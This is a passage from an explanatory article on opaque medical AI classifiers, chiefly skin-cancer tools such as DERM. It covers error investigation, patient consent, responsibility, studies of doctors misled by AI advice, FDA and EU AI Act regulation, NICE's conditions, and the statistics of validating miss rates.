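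A doctor can also test the classifier on the patient in the room by taking a second photograph without the ruler or in different light. If the classifier's answer changes, the doctor shouldn't rely on it. The doctor can do this without an explanation of the answer, but the test can't catch an error that stays the same in every photograph, such as a failure to recognise a pale melanoma.

### Learning from an error

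Opacity also makes it harder to prevent future errors. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, compare investigating a harmful mistake to using an aircraft's flight recorder. They think interpretable models would make such investigations faster and cheaper. *Stop comparing spells* warns that medicine is coming to depend on methods it can't repair when they fail.

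Testing can often find the cause of an error without inspecting the model. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that identified American patients who needed extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had received less care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The team discovered this by comparing the algorithm's scores with detailed patient records. Yoon and colleagues accept that the team succeeded, but point out that access to the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work easier.

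The same is true of skin classifiers, as Winkler's experiments with ink showed. But Winkler's team already suspected the ink, and testing helps much less when nobody knows what to suspect.

### Telling the patient

Quinn and colleagues argue that patients cannot give informed consent to an opaque recommendation because they cannot discuss the reasons for it. The recommendation may also hide a value judgement. For example, a system could recommend the chemotherapy that prolongs life the most, even though the patient would prefer a shorter life with less suffering.

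Durán and Jongsma reply that this harm comes from offering only one option. A system could rank several treatments and list the risks of each. The doctor could then discuss them with the patient without explaining the algorithm. Grote also doubts that patients would benefit from interpreting heat maps or statistical summaries themselves. He would have the doctor or a consent form describe in general terms how the system works.

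When a classifier flags a mole, its test results provide most of the information the patient needs. The doctor can say that about one in eleven people with this result has melanoma, and that a biopsy will usually confirm or rule it out. The value judgement is in choosing the threshold for flagging a mole, which determines how many healthy people have a biopsy for each melanoma found. A hospital can state this choice openly.

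The doctor can't say why this mole received a high score. Most patients may not mind that before a biopsy, but it matters more after a missed cancer, when the patient wants to know what went wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* examines this problem in Britain.

### Who is responsible?

Yoon and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that a system's opacity affects how much a doctor is to blame for its errors. A well-tested system mistakes a case of COVID-19 for a cold, and the patient goes home and becomes seriously ill. In one version the doctor fully understands the system's faulty reasoning, and in the other the doctor can't see it. If the first doctor is more to blame, then interpretability affects responsibility.

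That conclusion holds for the first doctor, who read a bad argument and went ahead anyway. But a doctor would more commonly have access to the reasoning and no time to read it. A readable system might then shift blame from its manufacturer to a doctor who had little chance of catching the error.

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners properly even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work. The comparison is weaker for a classifier, because a scanner produces an image for a doctor to interpret, while a classifier supplies the interpretation. Yoon and colleagues note that some systems already do doctors' work with little supervision, such as a phone app that screens for diabetic eye disease. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments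 on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation.

Records of testing and use can settle many questions of responsibility without anyone inspecting the weights. They can show which patients the manufacturer tested the classifier on, who chose the threshold, and whether the hospital used it on a part of the body that the instructions exclude. If a classifier tested only on light skin misses a melanoma on dark skin, the people who sold it or used it for dark skin bear some responsibility. But records can't make anyone accept the blame, and Rudin points out that companies profit from opaque models without necessarily being responsible for individual errors.

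### Is the doctor a black box too?

A doctor's reasoning is also partly hidden. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the human brain a black box and notes that people easily invent reasons for a decision after making it. An experienced dermatologist may sense that a mole looks wrong before they can say why. Some philosophers therefore think it is unfair to demand more transparency from a classifier than from a doctor.

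People can question a doctor in a way they can't question a classifier. Quinn and colleagues stress that consulted experts have to justify their advice, and that others can probe and criticise it. Questioning is useful even if the doctor's stated reason is partly invented, because it might reveal that a dermatologist didn't know the mole had grown, or was looking at the wrong photograph. Doctors are also easier to correct. A doctor who learns that a ruler isn't evidence of cancer can apply the lesson to every later patient, while a classifier needs retraining or an edit that may cause errors in other cases.

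A classifier is easier to experiment on than a doctor. A researcher can show it the same mole with and without a ruler, and it won't remember its first answer. Researchers can also measure its accuracy on thousands of cases, a test few doctors ever undergo. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that human decision-makers may be more transparent than an opaque system but less accurate.

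Wide use is a reason to trust a classifier less. If hundreds of clinics use the same classifier, they all share its blind spots, and a second opinion from the same system is not an independent check. A dermatologist's blind spot affects only that dermatologist's patients, and a colleague may not share it.

### Do explanations help doctors reject bad advice?

In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues tested how a skin classifier's advice affects diagnosis. More than 300 participants from 41 countries, most of them doctors, diagnosed dermoscopic images before and after seeing the advice. When the advice gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced improved the most. When the team altered the advice to favour a wrong diagnosis, it misled participants at every level of experience, including experts.

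Heat maps highlighted the skin around certain lesions, where sun damage is a clue to the diagnosis, and medical students learned to look there. But Grote notes that Tschandl's team left open whether explanations reduce diagnostic errors.

Wrong advice can greatly affect doctors' decisions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

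| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from biased advice. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients had developed acute breathing failure. Some of the advice participants received came from deliberately biased models, such as one that reported pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Participants were right 73.0% of the time without advice. The table shows how the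 advice changed their accuracy.

| Advice from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to biased advice, and even that small gain could be due to chance. They highlighted the wrong parts of the image, which should have helped participants spot the bad advice. Most participants either didn't notice or didn't treat this as a reason to reject the advice.

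Explanations may raise doctors' trust in a classifier without making their diagnoses much more accurate. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) built a melanoma classifier that labelled the signs it had found, in dermatologists' own terms, and marked them on the image. They asked 116 dermatologists to diagnose lesions alone, then with the classifier's answers, and then with its explanations as well. The average of the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the answers and to 73.2% with the explanations, though the second increase could have been due to chance. The explanations also raised their confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the classifier by about 18%. They trusted it more when its explanations matched their own reasons.

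This is close to what Ghassemi feared, though extra confidence does no harm when the diagnosis is right. In a more encouraging follow-up, the same group tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who scored 2.8 points higher with explanations than with the classifier's answers alone. Neither result shows that explanations help when the classifier is wrong, since an overall gain can come from doctors accepting more of its correct answers.

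Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no added errors.

Relying on a tool may also weaken the skill doctors need to check it, as Quinn and colleagues warned. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused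 the fall. If it did, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a classifier's errors would need to have them regularly diagnose patients without it.

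## What do regulators and hospitals require of such classifiers?

Regulators in the United States and Europe ask a classifier's manufacturer for test results, a description of how it built and checked the software, and clear limits on use. After approval, they want reports of any harm and some control over changes to the software. They do not ask anyone to explain how the classifier's weights produce a diagnosis, so testing has to provide most of the assurance that code review provides for an ordinary program.

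Testing can show that a classifier performs acceptably on average. But showing that it rarely misses a melanoma takes hundreds of cases, and showing the same for a small group of patients can take thousands. Each repair also requires new test cases. Incident reports seldom contain enough information to explain an error.

*The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that software too complex for its own developer to understand is probably unsuitable for health care. That standard would rule out nearly every deep neural network and is stricter than either the American or the European rules.

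### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a medical device. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices so far are in the middle class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their manufacturers usually take a route called 510(k), in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and test results to one already on the market. This route doesn't require them to show that patients do better with the new device. High-risk devices need full approval, backed by clinical evidence.

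In the US, software that gives doctors recommendations can be exempt from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Image classifiers don't qualify, because the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries after the September 4, 2026 update. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of them uses generative AI. The count is approximate because the FDA identifies these devices mainly by AI-related terms in their authorisation documents, as AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* explains.

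The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, recommends that manufacturers submit a description of their training and test data, results for different groups of patients, and a plan for monitoring accuracy after release. An appendix gives an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for, how well it works and where it may fail. The draft isn't yet in effect, and even the final version will be nonbinding. Finalising it is one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

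In April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of announcements, lists another notice about exempting such software, dated September 16.

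### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay much the same after approval, but developers often retrain classifiers. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers skip that submission for changes they described beforehand in a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on such plans for AI devices. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers an earlier version, a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. An invented plan for a skin classifier might include:

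```
Change:     fine-tune on images from a new dermatoscope
Test data:  300 melanomas and 1,000 moles, all new
Release if: sensitivity is at least 95%,
            specificity is at least 70%, and
            no more than 1% of cases are broken
Otherwise:  keep the old version
```

Like writing a program's tests before changing its code, this prevents a manufacturer from choosing an easier standard after seeing the results. The limit on broken cases protects patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly.

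A plan is less useful for a fault that nobody foresaw. If a hospital discovered that the classifier relied on rulers, the manufacturer could retrain it under the plan above only if the plan's description of the change covered the repair. It doesn't, so the repair would probably need a new submission.

### Europe's two sets of rules

In the European Union, a medical classifier must satisfy two laws. The older one, the Medical Device Regulation, requires clinical evidence, sound software development and monitoring after sale. For most AI devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks compliance before the manufacturer can use the CE mark, which allows the device to be sold. The newer law, the AI Act, treats these devices as high-risk. Its requirements include good data management, automatic records of use, accuracy, transparency and human oversight, according to the law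 firm Taylor Wessing.

The transparency rules in Article 13 of the AI Act require manufacturers to give hospitals enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The instructions must state its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must know that people tend to trust machines too much. Neither article requires an explanation of the weights or a human check of every result. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, such as those on credit, but this doesn't generally cover medical devices.

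These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The table gives the main current dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to decide which AI Act duties it can limit because the device rules already cover them |
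| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

These dates could still change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared. Taylor Wessing describes a Commission proposal that would make the device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

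Systems already on sale in August 2028 are exempt from most of the new duties until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining on a few thousand new images would count as a significant change. If it does, a manufacturer could have a reason to leave known weaknesses in an old classifier, though the device rules would still require it to deal with safety problems.

### One classifier in the NHS

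DERM, the skin-cancer classifier in the English hospital study, has been through most of these steps. It has a CE mark in Class III, the class for the highest-risk devices. Its maker, Skin Analytics, says it is the only AI certified at this level to work without a doctor (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*).

The CE mark made it legal to sell DERM, but the NHS also needed to know whether to use it. NICE's *Recommendations* allow NHS hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence, on several conditions:

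- A health professional reviews the result for anyone with black or brown skin.
- The NHS monitors DERM's accuracy regularly.
- The company confirms to NICE every year that the evidence is being collected as planned.

NICE can revise or withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't follow the evidence plan. Patients must give informed consent before a hospital uses AI in their care.

NICE's *Committee discussion* describes two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists, who saw the patients in person or judged photographs (teledermatology). The table gives the results for all skin cancers, with 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity.

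| Study and method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003, DERM | 96.0% (92.6 to 98.0) | 45.0% |
| DERM-003, dermatologists in person | 93.8% (90.0 to 96.3) | 77.4% |
| DERM-005, DERM | 94.0% (84.7 to 98.1) | 73.3% |
| DERM-005, teledermatology | 97.0% (88.7 to 99.5) | 71.9% |

The committee correctly concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but this is only weak evidence that it was as sensitive. The figures for DERM-005 are consistent with a sample of 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the dermatologists two. A study of that size could easily fail to detect a real difference, and neither study tested whether the two methods were equivalent.

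The evidence is thinnest for dark skin. None of the people in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. The company's own data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to justify dropping the human review. The FDA also asked for more evidence when it authorised DermaSensor, a hand-held device that analyses light scattered by a lesion, in 2024. It required the maker to keep testing the device on groups that were underrepresented in the original studies.

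Having a professional review every discharge would be safer but would undo much of the benefit of using DERM. NICE cites one estimate that this review would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But in a study at two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM recommended. Since DERM missed few cancers there, most of those patients must have had harmless lesions.

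DERM nevertheless began operating without a dermatologist in more places in autumn 2026. All 18 NHS trusts in South East England are adopting it over three years, which gives another 9 million people access. According to Stanciuc, the company's monitoring data show that DERM detects about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out.

The second figure is high partly because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. A hospital that discharged patients at random would be right about 94% of the time. Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 referrals, 60 of them cancers, and discharges 330 people. With a sensitivity of 98%, it misses about one cancer, and about 99.6% of its discharges are correct. With a sensitivity of 94%, it misses three or four, about three times as many, but the share of correct discharges falls by less than one percentage point, to 98.9%.

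Monitoring also depends on knowing what happened to each patient. The NHS data that NICE examined covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them had a final outcome and had been assessed by a recent version of DERM used in hospital services. Skin Analytics offers hospitals a discounted price of £35.90 per referral if they share their biopsy results, according to NICE's *The technologies*. But patients whom DERM discharges don't usually have a biopsy, so a missed cancer is usually found only if the patient returns.

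### How many melanomas prove a classifier safe?

Suppose a classifier catches every melanoma in a test of *n* melanomas. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If it misses each melanoma with probability *p*, the chance of no misses is:

chance of no misses = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

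upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the classifier has to catch 300 out of 300 melanomas. If it misses any, the test has to be larger.

| Melanomas missed | Melanomas needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | about 470 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 5 | about 1,050 |

Even a very good classifier would often fail the smallest test, which requires it to catch all 300 melanomas. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing.

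If 2% of the people examined have melanoma, a team has to examine about 15,000 people to find 300 cases. Testing the classifier on a group that accounts for 2% of all melanomas is much harder, because the team would need 300 / 0.02 = 15,000 melanomas to include 300 from that group, and would have to examine 750,000 people to find them.

The numbers for Britain are even worse. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups have less than 0.5% of the country's skin cancers, according to NICE. Stanciuc reports that DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers, so at that rate about 125 at most would be in these groups. Even if DERM had missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate for these groups would be 3 / 125, or 2.4%.

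A manufacturer can get more cases from the group it needs by seeking them out, for example in countries where more people have dark skin, but the results may not apply in Britain.

A miss rate below 1% is also a stricter target than dermatologists meet. A hospital might reasonably accept a classifier that is about as sensitive as its doctors, but this is hard to prove too. If both catch 95% of melanomas, a study would need about 1,500 melanomas for the doctors and another 1,500 for the classifier to have an 80% chance of showing that the classifier is no more than two percentage points worse. It would need fewer if both judged the same lesions.

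### Why a repair needs new test cases

After correcting the mistyped weight in the ABCD program, the programmer could rerun it on the same six lesions, because anyone can also read the corrected line and see that it matches the checklist. Nobody can check a repaired classifier by reading it this way, so test results are the only evidence that the repair worked. They can't show this if the developers used the test images to choose the repair.

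Suppose a classifier misses three of 300 test melanomas, and its developers retrain it until it catches all of them. The 3 / *n* rule would suggest a miss rate below 1%, but it assumes that nobody picked the classifier for doing well on those particular images. If the developers try 20 new versions that each really miss 1% of melanomas, any one of them has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is:

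1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because versions of the same network tend to miss the same images. Even so, a perfect score on the old test means much less than it did.

The team can still use the old images to find cases that the repair broke. To estimate the miss rate again, it needs melanomas that weren't used in the repair. Testing five repairs separately would take 1,500 new melanomas, and a screening service would have to examine about 75,000 people to find that many. With a change plan, the manufacturer may not need a new submission for each repair, but the team would still need new patients for each test.

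Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero, a new version of DERM, had been certified for use on a standard smartphone. NICE had noted that DERM's accuracy depends on trained staff taking high-quality photographs. The earlier studies therefore provide only limited evidence about the new version, which uses a different camera.

### Recalls and incident reports

Once a device is on sale, reports of harm and recalls could serve the same purpose as bug reports for ordinary software. American manufacturers have to tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. The most common problem, in 109 recalls, was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests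 that many of the faults were already there when the FDA reviewed the devices.

Individual safety reports are less informative. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 25%, and 35% didn't contain enough information to tell. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues found that a few products accounted for nearly all of the roughly 950 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. They argued that the reporting system, designed for physical devices, is poorly suited to problems such as a change in the patients or images a classifier is used on.

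The FDA's log of announcements for June to September 2026 lists dozens of recalls, corrections and alerts. Most concern products such as heart pumps, ventilators and surgical kits, and none concerns an image classifier. The log isn't a complete list of recalls, and classifiers may have caused less serious harm. But classifier errors are also much harder to notice than a broken pump. A melanoma that a classifier labels benign looks like any other negative result until the patient comes back.

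Even then, the hospital may not report a miss, because a single one is weak evidence of a fault and each hospital may see just one or two.

If someone does file a report, it may include only the classifier's answer and the later diagnosis. To find out whether a ruler or a new lamp caused the error, an investigator needs the photograph, the score, the threshold and the software version. They also need the same records for similar patients whom the classifier diagnosed correctly. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record their use automatically, but these records need only be kept for six months, and a missed melanoma can take longer to be discovered.
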